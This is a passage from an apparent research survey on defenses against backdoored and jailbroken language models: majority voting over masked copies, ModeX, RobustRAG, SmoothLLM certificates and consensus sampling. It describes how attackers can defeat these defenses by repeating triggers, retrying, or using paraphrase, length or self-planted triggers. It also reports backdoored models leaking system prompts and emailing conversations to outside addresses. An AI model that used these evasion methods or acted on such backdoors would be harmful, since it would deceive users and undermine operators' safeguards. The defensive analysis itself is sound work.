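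*ModeX* looks for the largest group before it picks a typical answer. Choi and Li (2026), who propose it in *ModeX*, measure how many single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences each pair of answers shares. The method then works in three steps:

1. It splits the answers into two groups where the similarity between the groups is weakest.
2. It keeps the group with more members and splits again, until no clear division remains.
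3. It returns the answer in the remaining group that is most similar to the others.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, choosing among 16 answers this way raised the share of correct programs by Qwen, an open-weight model, from 69.9% to 75.6%. Choi and Li assume that good answers form a cluster and errors are scattered. They acknowledge that the method can reinforce an error if the model makes it repeatedly. Backdoor training can cause this problem because it teaches the model to repeat the same error.

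### How four payloads can beat six honest answers

Suppose the user asks for the function from the first section, which reads names from a file and sorts them. The operator gets ten answers. Four contain nearly identical code that sorts the names but also sends the file to the attacker's server. The other six are harmless but worded differently. Three are short scripts, and three use a data-analysis library and include a long explanation.

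These invented scores give the average word overlap between two different answers, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts:

| | Payload (4 answers) | Honest, short script (3) | Honest, library (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest, short script | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Honest, library | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding scores each of the ten answers by adding up its similarity to the other nine, then returns the answer with the highest score. A payload answer scores 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.6, while an honest short script scores 1.7 and an honest library version 1.3. The user therefore gets the payload, although 60% of the answers are honest.

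Grouping doesn't fix this. If the operator clusters answers whose similarity is above 0.5, the four payload answers form one cluster and each honest answer is alone. ModeX also fails, but in two steps. It first separates the three library versions from the other seven answers and keeps the larger group. It then separates the three short scripts from the four payload answers and again keeps the larger group, which leaves no honest answers.

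ModeX would succeed if the honest answers were more alike. If the similarity were 0.3 between any two honest answers and 0.2 between an honest answer and a payload, the first split would separate the four payloads from the six honest answers, and ModeX would keep the six. Minimum Bayes risk decoding would still return the payload, which would score 3.9 against 2.3 for an honest answer.

A measure of meaning makes the honest answers look alike, since they all do the same job. Suppose it gives any two of them a similarity of 0.9 and any two payload answers 0.95. The result now depends on how similar it considers an honest answer and a payload:

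| Measure | Honest–payload similarity | Payload score | Best honest score | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.1–0.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 | Payload |
| Meaning, sending the file counts as a major difference | 0.2 | 4.05 | 5.3 | Honest |
| Meaning, sending the file counts as a detail | 0.85 | 7.95 | 7.9 | Payload |

With these numbers, the honest answers are selected only if their similarity to the payload is below 0.825. That is likely when the payload replaces the whole answer, but much less likely when it adds one sentence or one line to a correct answer. Bertsch and colleagues warn that the selection has the same weaknesses as its similarity measure. They cite earlier work on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that is insensitive to names and numbers. Selecting translations with COMET therefore produced more errors in both. A payload can be the same kind of small difference,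 such as a brand name in an advertisement or a changed number in a security setting.

Clustering by meaning has the same weakness. A rule that groups answers with similarity above 0.8 would put all ten in one cluster in the last case. ModeX would still separate the four answers from the six in this simplified example, but ordinary differences between honest answers could hide the small gap between 0.85 and 0.9.

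For code, the operator can compare behavior instead of text. Chen and colleagues describe an established method that runs every program on the same inputs, groups programs with the same output and picks one from the largest group. This handles differences in wording well. But all ten functions here return the same sorted list, so they fall into one group, and a random pick still has a 40% chance of containing the payload. The operator would also have to run each program in a sandbox and record its actions, such as opening network connections.

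The same arithmetic can favor the defender. When the payload is a jailbroken answer, the correct outputs are refusals, which are short and nearly identical, while the jailbroken answers are long and varied. The selection could then return a refusal even if only four of ten outputs are refusals and the other six are jailbroken. But on harmless prompts, if masking makes four of ten copies unintelligible, the model may answer all four with the same apology, and the selection may return that apology instead of one of the six useful answers.

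### Building a new answer from keywords

RobustRAG, the defense by Xiang and colleagues, produces a new answer instead of choosing one. It protects systems that look up documents before answering against attackers who plant some of those documents. The model answers the question several times, each time with a different group of documents, so one malicious document can affect only one of the answers. An operator could use the same aggregation with masked copies instead of document groups.

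Keyword aggregation has four steps:

1. Extract the keywords and key phrases from each answer, skipping answers that say "I don't know".
2. Count how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing to its count.
3. Keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers counted and α and β are settings.
4. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, and ask for a final answer.

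RobustRAG reduced the success of two kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%, and comes with a guarantee. But the tests focus on one malicious document out of ten. Masking can easily leave four payloads out of ten, and a brand name that appears in all four would pass a threshold of three. Raising the threshold to five would remove the brand name, but also every correct keyword that appears in fewer than five answers.

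The last step is a bigger problem because RobustRAG puts the user's original question into the final prompt. It is designed to defend only against malicious documents. In a backdoor attack, the question contains the trigger, so the payload can appear in the final answer even if none of its keywords survived. The operator could use a masked version of the question instead, but the defense would then depend on that one copy not activating the backdoor. Alternatively, a trusted second model could write the final answer.

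Reducing a long answer to keywords also loses much of its information, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. An alphabetical list containing "aspirin", "avoid" and "ibuprofen" doesn't show which drug to avoid. For code, a list of function names leaves out the logic.

### Choosing one token at a time

RobustRAG's other method combines the copies while the model is still writing. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every next token for each copy separately, and the operator adds up these probabilities across the copies. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the token with the highest total becomes the next token. Otherwise the model chooses the next token using the question but no documents. Every copy then continues from the same partial answer.

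This largely solves the problem of different wordings, because all the copies contribute to one text. It requires access to token probabilities, so an operator who can only send prompts and read answers can't use it.

A minority of copies can still determine the next token if they give it a high enough probability. Suppose four copies each give the first token of a payload a probability of 0.95, for a total of 3.8. The six copies without the trigger have several reasonable continuations, so each gives its top token only 0.5. Even if they all have the same top token, its total is 3.0 and the payload token wins. These six can still steer the text away at later tokens, since the payload needs the highest total at each step. But once the answer contains half a line of malicious code, completing that line may be the most likely continuation even for a copy without the trigger.

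The fallback would also have to change, because the question alone contains the whole trigger. Xiang and colleagues set the margin η to zero for short answers, which avoids the fallback except in an exact tie. For long answers, they found that a positive margin made robustness easier to prove.

### Having a model merge the answers

The last option is to give all the answers to a model and ask it to write one answer from them. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested how well such systems work when some contributions are bad, in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. In their setup, three models wrote answers, three more revised them, and a seventh wrote the final version. When one of the seven had instructions to mislead the others, the system's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 49.2% to 37.9%.

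The damage was greater in a reading test where the final model had no access to the passage and each of the other models saw only part of it. One deceptive model lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Larger final models resisted better, but their accuracy also fell as the number of deceptive models grew. The deceptive models were prompted to argue for false answers, so a planted payload may behave differently.

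The reading test resembles the operator's choice of whether to give the merging model the original prompt. Including the prompt exposes the model to the trigger, but without the prompt the model can't check the answers against the request and has to rely on the answers alone.

Merging can also be a weaker defense than voting, because a merging model often keeps useful-looking material from any of the answers. If two answers contradict each other, the model may keep only one of the conflicting claims. But a payload such as an advertisement doesn't contradict the other answers, so it could end up in the merged answer even if only one of ten answers contains it. To win a vote with a good judge, it would have to appear in more than half of them.

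Long answers are also difficult to combine because masking may have turned the copies into different questions. In the earlier warfarin example, a model that merges a list of suitable painkillers with a list of painkillers to avoid may produce fluent but dangerous advice.

Code is harder to merge than prose because its parts depend on each other. If one answer stores names in a list and another stores them in a dictionary, a program that joins half of each usually won't run. But a backdoor's payload may be a self-contained line that works wherever the merging model puts it. It is therefore safer to choose one complete program and test it than to combine several.

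In multi-step tool use, a model acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. If each copy runs to the end before the operator combines the results, a payload may already have deleted files. A merged report may also describe a sequence of actions that no copy carried out.

The operator can instead get a proposed next action from every copy, combine the proposals and carry out only one action. Tool calls are easier to compare than prose because they have a fixed format with a command and its settings. But the copies that don't produce the payload may propose different sensible actions, such as opening a file or searching for it first, and split their votes while the copies that do produce it agree. Tool results can also contain a trigger, so the operator has to mask them at every step.

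### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | What it needs | How a backdoor can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and vote (SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth) | A judge that recognizes the payload | The judge passes an advertisement or code flaw, and the random pick returns it |
| Refusal counting (RA-LLM) | A model that refuses harmful requests once the trigger is broken | The question is harmless, so the user gets the answer to the original prompt |
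| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | A similarity measure that registers the payload | Nearly identical payloads score higher than varied honest answers |
| Largest cluster (ModeX) | Honest answers that form one group | Honest answers split into groups smaller than the payload's |
| Universal self-consistency | A trusted model that can compare many answers | The selection prompt contains the trigger |
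| Keyword aggregation (RobustRAG) | Short answers and a final prompt without the trigger | The final prompt repeats the original question |
| Next-token aggregation (RobustRAG) | Token probabilities for every copy | A few confident copies outweigh many uncertain ones |
| Merging by a model | A trusted model that can check the answers | The model keeps a payload that appears in only one answer |

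## What guarantees exist for free-text answers?

Most proofs for text generators work by first converting each answer into a label, usually yes or no. The operator can then count votes as with a classifier, but the proof covers only the label. Two answers that a judge labels harmless can differ completely, and both can be wrong.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get labels from models that answer questions about images. A judge can label each answer harmful or harmless. If the model controls a robot, each possible command can be a label. A second model can also group answers with the same meaning and treat each group as a label. The researchers add noise only to the image, so their certificates don't cover triggers in a text prompt, but their analysis of judge errors is still relevant to any vote over such labels.

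Suppose a judge mislabels each answer with probability e and accepts a share v of the answers. The share that really is acceptable is then

$$p = \frac{v-e}{1-2e}$$

Seferis and colleagues conclude that if v is above one half and e is below one half, the true share is at least v, even if e is unknown.

The formula assumes that the judge accepts bad answers as often as it rejects good ones, which is unlikely with a hidden payload. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer but misses 40% of planted advertisements. If it accepts 65% of all answers, about 42% of all answers are free of advertisements, but the formula gives 78%, even though the judge's overall error rate is 23%, well below one half.

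### SmoothLLM's defense success probability

Robey and colleagues calculate the chance that the user of SmoothLLM receives an answer that the judge doesn't label a jailbreak. They call this the defense success probability (DSP). With N perturbed copies and a majority vote, it is

$$\text{DSP} = \sum_{t\ge N/2}\frac{N!}{t!\,(N-t)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-t}\,\alpha^{t}$$

Here α is the chance that one copy produces an acceptable answer, and t is the number of copies that do. The sum starts at N/2, rounded up, because a tie counts as a success for the defense.

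This is the same binomial calculation as for masking, so the result depends on α. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that changing k or more of its characters always disables the attack and changing fewer never does. Suppose the prompt has n characters, the attack string accounts for w of them, and the defense changes d characters at random. Then

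$$\alpha = \binom{n}{d}^{-1}\sum_{i\ge k}\binom{w}{i}\binom{n-w}{d-i}$$

apart from a small correction for random replacements that happen to match the original character.

If the judge can't recognize the payload, α and the DSP are both 100%, even if every user receives it.

### Relaxing the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna, using jailbreak prompts for 500 harmful requests. The ASR didn't drop to zero at any particular number of changed characters. It fell quickly at first and then leveled off, roughly following the curve

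$$\text{ASR}(i) = ae^{-bi}+c$$

where i is the number of changed characters. For one combination of model and perturbation, they estimated c at about 0.043. On that curve, the attack would still succeed more than 4% of the time however many characters the defense changed, so no value of k satisfies the strict assumption.

They therefore propose a weaker assumption, (k, ε)-unstable, under which the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once the defense has changed at least k characters of the attack string. Multiplying the strict value of α by 1 − ε then gives a lower bound, because the calculation counts every copy with fewer than k changes as a failure.

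One of their examples has a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string. The defense changes 24 characters in each of ten copies, and k is 8. The formulas give:

| Assumption | α | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (ε = 0) | 0.863 | 99.9% |
| ε = 0.05 | at least 0.820 | at least 99.6% |
| ε = 0.3 | at least 0.604 | at least 84% |
| ε = 0.5 | at least 0.431 | at least 45% |

A small ε makes little difference here, but at ε = 0.5 the bound on α is below one half, so voting may no longer help.

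The 99.6% figure requires ε to be at most 0.05 for the particular prompt, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from an average over many prompts. An average of 5% could mean that one attack string in 20 survives every perturbation. The vote would then always fail against that string, and the average DSP could be as low as 94.9%. The estimate also applies only to the attacks they measured, and other attacks might survive perturbation more often.

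### The Disrupt-and-Rectify theorem

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a condition for any defense that perturbs copies and takes a majority vote. Their own method damages each copy and then repairs it with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites. A judge labels each answer as accepting or refusing the request. The vote refuses a harmful request with probability at least 1 − δ if

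$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where α is now the chance that a single copy leads to a refusal.

For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.887, while the exact binomial sum requires only about 0.70. In the strict case above, α is 0.863, so the theorem can't certify a 95% chance of success, although the exact sum gives 99.9%. With 100 copies, the α required by the theorem falls to 0.62, but it stays above one half however many copies are used.

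The theorem doesn't say how large α is for a given attack. To link α to the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume

$$\alpha(u) \ge \alpha(0)+Lu$$

where u is the share of the prompt that the defense disrupts. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant normally limits how fast a function can change, while this inequality requires α to rise at some minimum rate. It is another way of assuming that the attack is fragile. If a backdoor tolerates damage well, L is close to zero and the theorem offers no useful guarantee.

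Lin and colleagues argue that repairing the copies increases L because the rewrite changes the prompt further. Those changes don't always help against a backdoor, because a spelling correction can turn "Curent year: 2024" back into the trigger "Current year: 2024".

In tests on Vicuna, the best version of the defense cut the attack success rate (ASR) of GCG, which adds a string of nonsense to the prompt, from 95% to zero. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, the ASR fell only from 80% to 38%. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives no guarantee when α is too low.

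The theorem also covers only the decision to refuse. If the vote accepts the request, the method answers the original question without the attack string. But an operator receives a single prompt and doesn't know which part is the attack, so they would have to answer the whole prompt, including the trigger, as RA-LLM does.

### A backdoor is as fragile as its attacker makes it

GCG searches for a jailbreak string that works on a finished model, using about 256,000 queries by default. The resulting strings are fragile because the search tests only intact strings and doesn't select for ones that would still work with typos. PAIR's persuasive prompts are less fragile because a few typos rarely change their meaning. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and leveled off higher.

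During training, a backdoor attacker sets how fragile the trigger is. Adding misspelled and partial triggers to the poisoned data raises k or ε. Training the model to ignore near misses lowers them, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also mentions the possibility of such training.

Partial-trigger tests by Raghuram et al. and Bullwinkel et al. showed that fragility varies widely. An operator who doesn't have the trigger can't measure k or ε, and so can't calculate the DSP for their own model.

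Short triggers are also a problem because random changes may miss them. Suppose the eight-character trigger "BadMagic" appears in the same 240-character prompt, and the defense again changes 24 characters in each of ten copies. If changing any one character disables the trigger, α is 0.575 and the DSP is 79%. If disabling it takes two changes, α falls to 0.185 and the DSP to 2.4%.

Overwriting a continuous patch of 24 characters does worse. The patch touches an eight-character trigger about 14% of the time when the trigger is in the middle of the prompt, but only 3.7% of the time when it is at the end. Li, Han and colleagues found that a trigger's position had little effect on how well it worked, so an attacker who writes the prompt can put the trigger last.

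### RobustRAG limits the number of bad documents

RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues' defense for systems that look up documents, generates separate answers from the documents, and one malicious document can corrupt only one of those answers, whatever it contains. Its certificate therefore doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is.

For keyword aggregation, the proof works out which keywords an attacker could add to the final prompt or keep out of it:

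1. Count the keywords in the answers from the documents that the attacker can't change.
2. Keywords that already reach the threshold always stay in.
3. Keywords too rare to reach it with the attacker's help always stay out.
4. The attacker controls the keywords in between. The procedure runs the model on every possible combination of them and records the worst score.

This goes further than certifying one label because it lists every answer the system could give. The list can be long, since 15 undecided keywords allow 32,768 combinations. The procedure stops if more than 15 keywords are undecided.

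The certificate for token-by-token aggregation uses the fact that a probability can't exceed 1. One malicious document can therefore add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the attacker can't change the choice. Otherwise, the procedure follows both possible continuations.

With Mistral-7B, ten documents and keyword aggregation, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of the recent-news questions in RealtimeQA. For 38% of the questions, the proof guaranteed a correct answer whatever an attacker put in one document. "Correct" here means that the reference answer appears somewhere in the response, so neither percentage measures whether the rest of the response is accurate. For short biographies, a language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average grade was 64.8 without an attack, and the average certified minimum was 46.6.

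An operator with a backdoored model can't use this proof. Calculating the certificate requires clean documents and a reference answer, but the operator's prompt may already contain a trigger, and the operator doesn't know the correct answer. The proof also requires a limit on how many answers the attacker can corrupt, and random masking sets none because a trigger can remain unmasked in every copy. Dividing the prompt's words among ten copies would confine a two-word trigger to at most two of them, but each copy would contain only a tenth of the request.

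### Certificates against poisoned training data

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies generated text against an attacker who changes a limited number of training examples. The method divides the examples into separate sets and trains a model on each, so one poisoned example can affect only one model. The models then vote on every token.

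A free-text answer can have two guarantees. It is stable if the attacker can't change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker can't turn it into an answer from a specified harmful set. Stability is often too strict for free text, since replacing "You should" with "To clean this" does no harm. Validity allows such changes but rules out, for example, advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

Suppose 20 models have written "Mix the bleach with" and vote on the next word. Nine choose "water", seven "cold" and four "plain", and none chooses "ammonia". One poisoned example could move a vote from "water" to "cold" and produce a tie, so the word isn't certifiably stable against even one change. For "ammonia" to win, the attacker would have to move six votes to it, four from "water" and two from "cold", leaving those two words with five each. The answer is therefore valid against up to five poisoned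 examples.

The largest test used 500 copies of a small OLMo model, each fine-tuned on 100 examples to choose among 150 software tools. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system choose a different valid tool call.

Guarantees for ordinary chat were much shorter. With 20 OLMo-1B models, the best method certified an average of about eight tokens as stable against one poisoned example and less than one token against nine. The basic validity method certified about 21 tokens against one poisoned example and nine tokens against nine examples.

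In separate attack tests, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data to make models mention a target such as Tesla. Voting cut the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Those results are encouraging, but the certificates don't explain them, because that much poison can easily reach all 20 training sets.

The certificate applies to any fixed prompt, including one with a trigger, so it is a form of the training guarantee described earlier. It requires the training data, control of the training and clean starting weights. A person who downloads one finished model has none of these, and copying that model 20 times would copy its backdoor too. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open challenge. For validity, the operator must also specify the harmful answers in advance, which is difficult when the payload is unknown.

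### Answers that several models could have written

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid both the judge and the list of harmful answers. Their method uses several models, of which at least s should be safe:

1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each model was to write that exact answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all of them.
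4. If the answer fails, try again, and give no answer after R failures.

A payload that only one backdoored model is likely to write almost always fails the third step. For any set of unsafe answers, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. To get a payload through, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in enough models that fewer than s are safe.

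The weakness is how often the system gives no answer. If two of three models are safe and their output probabilities overlap by 0.2, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is at most 12%. For long text, Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with length, because two good models rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long answer. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), excludes models that appear unsafe during sampling, but it still assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

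The proof applies to any collection of output probabilities, so an operator could try it with masked copies of one prompt in place of separate models. The operator would need token probabilities and a reliable minimum for the number of safe copies. If most copies contained the payload, they could block every answer, which is better for the operator than letting them win a vote. But long answers to differently masked prompts would probably overlap very little. The published experiments used synthetic data and images, and in the image test the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

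### Correctness of long answers

None of these proofs guarantees that a long answer from a backdoored chat model is correct. A weak bound does follow from the deletion argument for classifiers, in which a copy loses all r inserted trigger words with probability p^r. If the operator returns the answer to a single copy, then

$$\Pr[\text{correct with trigger}] \ge p^r \, \Pr[\text{correct without trigger}]$$

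where both sides refer to answers from randomly shortened prompts. This needs no judge and holds for any activation rule. But if the model answers 20% of half-deleted requests correctly, the bound guarantees only 10% with a one-word trigger and 5% with a two-word trigger.

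## How does the defense fare against planted backdoors and attackers who adapt?

Few direct tests have been run on backdoored text generators, and most used a single perturbed copy of each prompt with no vote. They still give some idea of how a vote would perform. Several recent attacks use triggers that random masking can't reach.

### Deleting prompt tokens from a backdoored diffusion model

The test closest to random masking comes from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (May 2026). The researchers used an attack they call ShadowMask to plant a backdoor in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. In poisoned training examples, ShadowMask puts the trigger where mask symbols would normally go, so the model learns to turn the trigger into the payload.

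With the trigger "scooted", the backdoored model always produced the payload, a sentence demanding that the reader ignore earlier instructions and output the system prompt. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded answers to 256 clean prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. The backdoored model passed on 82.0% of the prompts, compared with 85.3% for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

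The researchers then deleted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the tokens in each question and ran the model once on what was left. Below 10% deletion, the attack success rate mostly stayed above 90%. At 10% or more, the pass rate fell below 70% for the clean model and below 60% for the backdoored one. The researchers concluded that random deletion is not an effective defense against their attack.

If the trigger is one token, deleting 5% of the tokens leaves it in place 95% of the time, whatever the attacker did in training, so the high attack success rate doesn't show that this backdoor is unusually robust. The loss of quality on clean inputs is more worrying, because a majority vote needs a deletion rate above 50% to defeat a one-token trigger, and answers were already much worse at 10%.

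Adding a vote at the tested rates would raise the ASR. At 20% deletion, a single copy loses a one-token trigger 20% of the time, but a majority of eleven copies loses it only about 1% of the time, so the ASR would rise from about 80% to about 99%. RA-LLM's lower threshold wouldn't help either, because RA-LLM counts refusals and the test questions were harmless.

Voting might recover some of the utility lost on clean prompts, because each copy is missing different tokens. If every copy of every clean prompt had an independent 70% chance of a good answer, a majority of eleven copies would be good 92% of the time, though the operator would still need a way to pick one of the good answers. But if 30% of the prompts failed in every copy, voting wouldn't help. The average pass rate would be 70% in both cases, so it can't show whether voting would recover any utility.

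The same researchers tried paraphrasing, again with one copy per prompt, on a backdoor whose trigger was an emoji. The attack success rate fell only from 100% to 94.9%, while the pass rate fell from 82.8% to 66.4%. In the example they print, the paraphrase kept the emoji.

### The missing test

None of the studies cited here tests SmoothLLM, RA-LLM or a similar full ensemble on a chat model with a planted backdoor. The closest is He and colleagues' test of FRS on LLaMA3-8B, but it used labels and added noise to the weights, so it provides little evidence about masking alone or about free text.

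This section also includes no test of an attacker who trained a backdoor specifically to beat a masking vote. Researchers built the attacks below for other reasons, and their effect on a vote is mostly inferred.

### Repeating the trigger, or the attempt

The cheapest countermeasure needs no new training. An attacker who writes the prompt can type the trigger several times, and masking then has to break every occurrence. If one intact occurrence is enough to fire the backdoor, the chance that a copy is safe at a mask rate of 0.7 is:

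| Trigger | Typed once | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 2 tokens, both needed | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 5 tokens, all needed | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

A one-token trigger typed twice wins the vote more than half the time. Repetition helps the attacker much less when a long trigger needs all its tokens, though the figures overstate the defense's effectiveness if the model can combine surviving words from different occurrences of the trigger.

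The perturbation step fails here, but a different perturbation would help. For each copy, the operator can decide once per distinct word whether to hide it, and apply that decision to every occurrence. Ten repeats of "cf" then count as one. This resembles TextGuard's rule of assigning each word in the vocabulary to a group. The drawback for ordinary prompts is that a name the user mentions four times can now disappear completely from a copy.

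An attacker can respond by using several different triggers. Li and colleagues include two designs like this in their benchmark: MTBA, which uses multiple trigger tokens, and CTBA, which distributes a combined trigger over the prompt. On Llama-2-7B with the triggers intact, the jailbreak attack success rate was 84% for MTBA and 85% for CTBA, close to the 88% for a single trigger word. If each token works alone, an attacker can put all of them in one prompt, and any token that survives masking can activate the backdoor. If the backdoor needs the whole combination, masking any one token can disable it, which favors the defender.

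An attacker can also retry the same prompt, because each request gets new masks. In the earlier example, with eleven copies, a mask rate of 0.5 and a trigger that needs both of its two tokens, the defense fails on 3.4% of attempts. Over 20 attempts, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Using 51 copies would cut the failure rate to less than one in 1,000 per attempt. Reusing the same masks for repeated prompts takes less compute, but the attacker can change a word to draw new ones. Retrying isn't a concern when an innocent user sets off the backdoor, because that user isn't trying to get the payload.

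### Triggers that tolerate rewording

Some attackers train the model to respond to a whole family of triggers. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite each prompt so that the rewriting is the trigger. Each prompt gets its own version of the trigger, so there is no fixed word or phrase to find.

The attacker trains the rewriting model against two detectors that try to tell rewritten prompts from originals. The rewrite has to keep the prompt's meaning and be recognizable to the stronger detector (Mistral 7B) but not to the weaker one (TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters). Success with the stronger detector shows that a model of that size can learn the pattern. Without the weaker detector, the rewriting model inserted the same string every time. The attacker then poisons as little as 3% of the data that teaches the victim model which of two answers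 people prefer, by adding the trigger to prompts and swapping the labels so that the harmful answer is marked as the better one.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested how much variation the backdoor tolerates by sampling 100 rewrites for each of 512 test prompts. On average, 40–60% of the rewrites worked as triggers, compared with 10–20% for a model that had only been told to rephrase prompts in an informal style. The triggers also survived translation into each of three other languages and back, but so did the fixed triggers used for comparison.

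The sampled rewrites were fluent and came from the attacker's own model, so the 40–60% isn't an estimate of how often the backdoor would fire under random masking. If it did fire in about half of the masked copies, the vote would be nearly tied, and small differences between prompts would decide the outcome. The attacker could then sample many rewrites and keep those that get past the defense.

The perturbation step is again the weak point, because the altered copies may still belong to the family of triggers. Paraphrasing instead is unlikely to help, since the attacker trained the backdoor on paraphrases. Heavier masking removes more of the pattern but also more of the question. Having a trusted model restate the request in a fixed, plain format is more promising, because it would replace most of the attacker's phrasing. But the triggers survive translation, so some of the pattern may lie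 in what the prompt asks for and in what order.

### Prompt length as the trigger

A trigger can also be a property of the whole prompt, such as its length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reaches a certain number of tokens. The trigger can be a minimum length, a range or one exact length, and the text can be ordinary. Across four open-weight models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, the attack success rate (ASR) on a news classification task was above 96% for all three types of trigger. Training with 90 poisoned examples was enough for an average ASR of 91%.

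The same trigger works on generated text. In one test with a threshold of 64 tokens, a model leaked its system prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. In another, a conversation's growing length set off the backdoor without an attacker's help. Once a chat passed 700 tokens, the model wrote a tool call to email the conversation to an outside address in 78% of trials, and in 75% the email contained the history. Below 500 tokens, this happened in 1% of trials.

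Replacing words with a visible mask symbol does nothing against a trigger based on input length, because every copy has about as many tokens as the original. All the copies produce the payload, so the attacker wins the vote at any mask rate.

Hiding tokens from the model's attention probably doesn't work either. Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30–60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changed only the tokens' position numbers. With normal numbering, the model gave the attacker's label 24% of the time, which is roughly how often that label is correct. Numbering the tokens in steps of two raised this to 82%, and in steps of three to 100%. Adding 50 padding tokens that the model's attention ignores had no effect. The backdoor was therefore responding to the distances between the visible tokens. An operator who hides every second token of a 100-token prompt without renumbering the rest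 creates the same spacing as in the 82% case.

Deletion is different because it shortens the prompt. A prompt of L tokens keeps about (1−p)L of them, so most copies fall below a threshold τ when

$$p > 1-\frac{\tau}{L}$$

For a threshold of 90, this means a rate above 0.1 for a 100-token prompt and above 0.7 for a 300-token one. In practice the operator needs a higher rate, because the learned threshold isn't sharp and prompts slightly below it can still trigger the backdoor. Wen and colleagues saw this with ONION, an existing defense that removes improbable words. ONION shortened prompts from 100.0 to 89.9 tokens on average, but the ASR fell only to 90.5%.

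Changing the length of a clean prompt can also trigger the backdoor. If the trigger is a length of 60 to 70 tokens, deleting 35% of a clean 100-token prompt puts most copies in that range. Lengthening a prompt can do the same, as Wen and colleagues found when they tested STRIP, a detection method that mixes each input with unrelated text, using 15 copies per input. The mixing added about 60 tokens, pushing inputs of 65–70 tokens well past the backdoor's 90-token threshold. The copies' first output tokens then matched almost perfectly, although the original inputs were too short to trigger the backdoor.

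The best defense against a backdoor triggered by input length is to vary the length on purpose. Wen and colleagues suggest testing a model on inputs with similar meanings and controlled lengths, and looking for sudden changes in behavior. An operator could do something similar while serving requests, by making some copies much shorter than others and comparing the model's answers. Summarizing the older parts of a long chat would lose less information than deleting words at random. Neither approach helps much if the attacker sets the threshold so low that most real requests exceed it, because a request cut to below that length may no longer contain the question.

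In a further experiment, the backdoor activated only if the input started with the string "cf" and met a minimum length. Requiring both makes accidental activation rarer, but it also makes the backdoor vulnerable to masking again, since hiding "cf" is enough to disable it.

### Triggers in the model's own replies

An operator who masks only the newest message leaves the rest of the conversation intact. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, built a backdoor that exploits this. The attacker first asks a harmless question, for example about volcanoes, that is likely to make the model use the word "dormant". That word in the model's reply is the trigger. The attacker then sends a harmful request with nothing unusual in it, and the model complies.

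The poisoned data paired each such conversation with a near-copy whose first reply lacked the word and whose second reply was a refusal. In tests on four models, the attack succeeded in 84–100% of conversations where the word had appeared. Where it hadn't, the models refused 83–100% of the harmful requests. The first question elicited the word in only 22–65% of conversations, but Zhang and colleagues chose questions that would leave enough conversations without the word to measure. They report that questions better at eliciting the word do so nearly 100% of the time.

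The attack success rate stayed between 71% and 100% in tests of three defenses that examine or alter text: ONION, translation into another language and back, and RAP, which checks how an output responds to a small change in the input. None of the three takes a vote over masked copies.

A vote wouldn't help if every copy contains the same unaltered history. The operator has to perturb the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies. The defense can then treat "dormant" like any other one-word trigger. A reply about dormant volcanoes may well use the word several times, so the operator should hide all occurrences together.

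There is some evidence that removing the word would work. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conversations that were identical except that the earlier reply contained either "dormant" or "serene". In 95 of 100 pairs, an internal signal associated with refusing was weaker with "dormant". They didn't check in this experiment whether the model went on to refuse.

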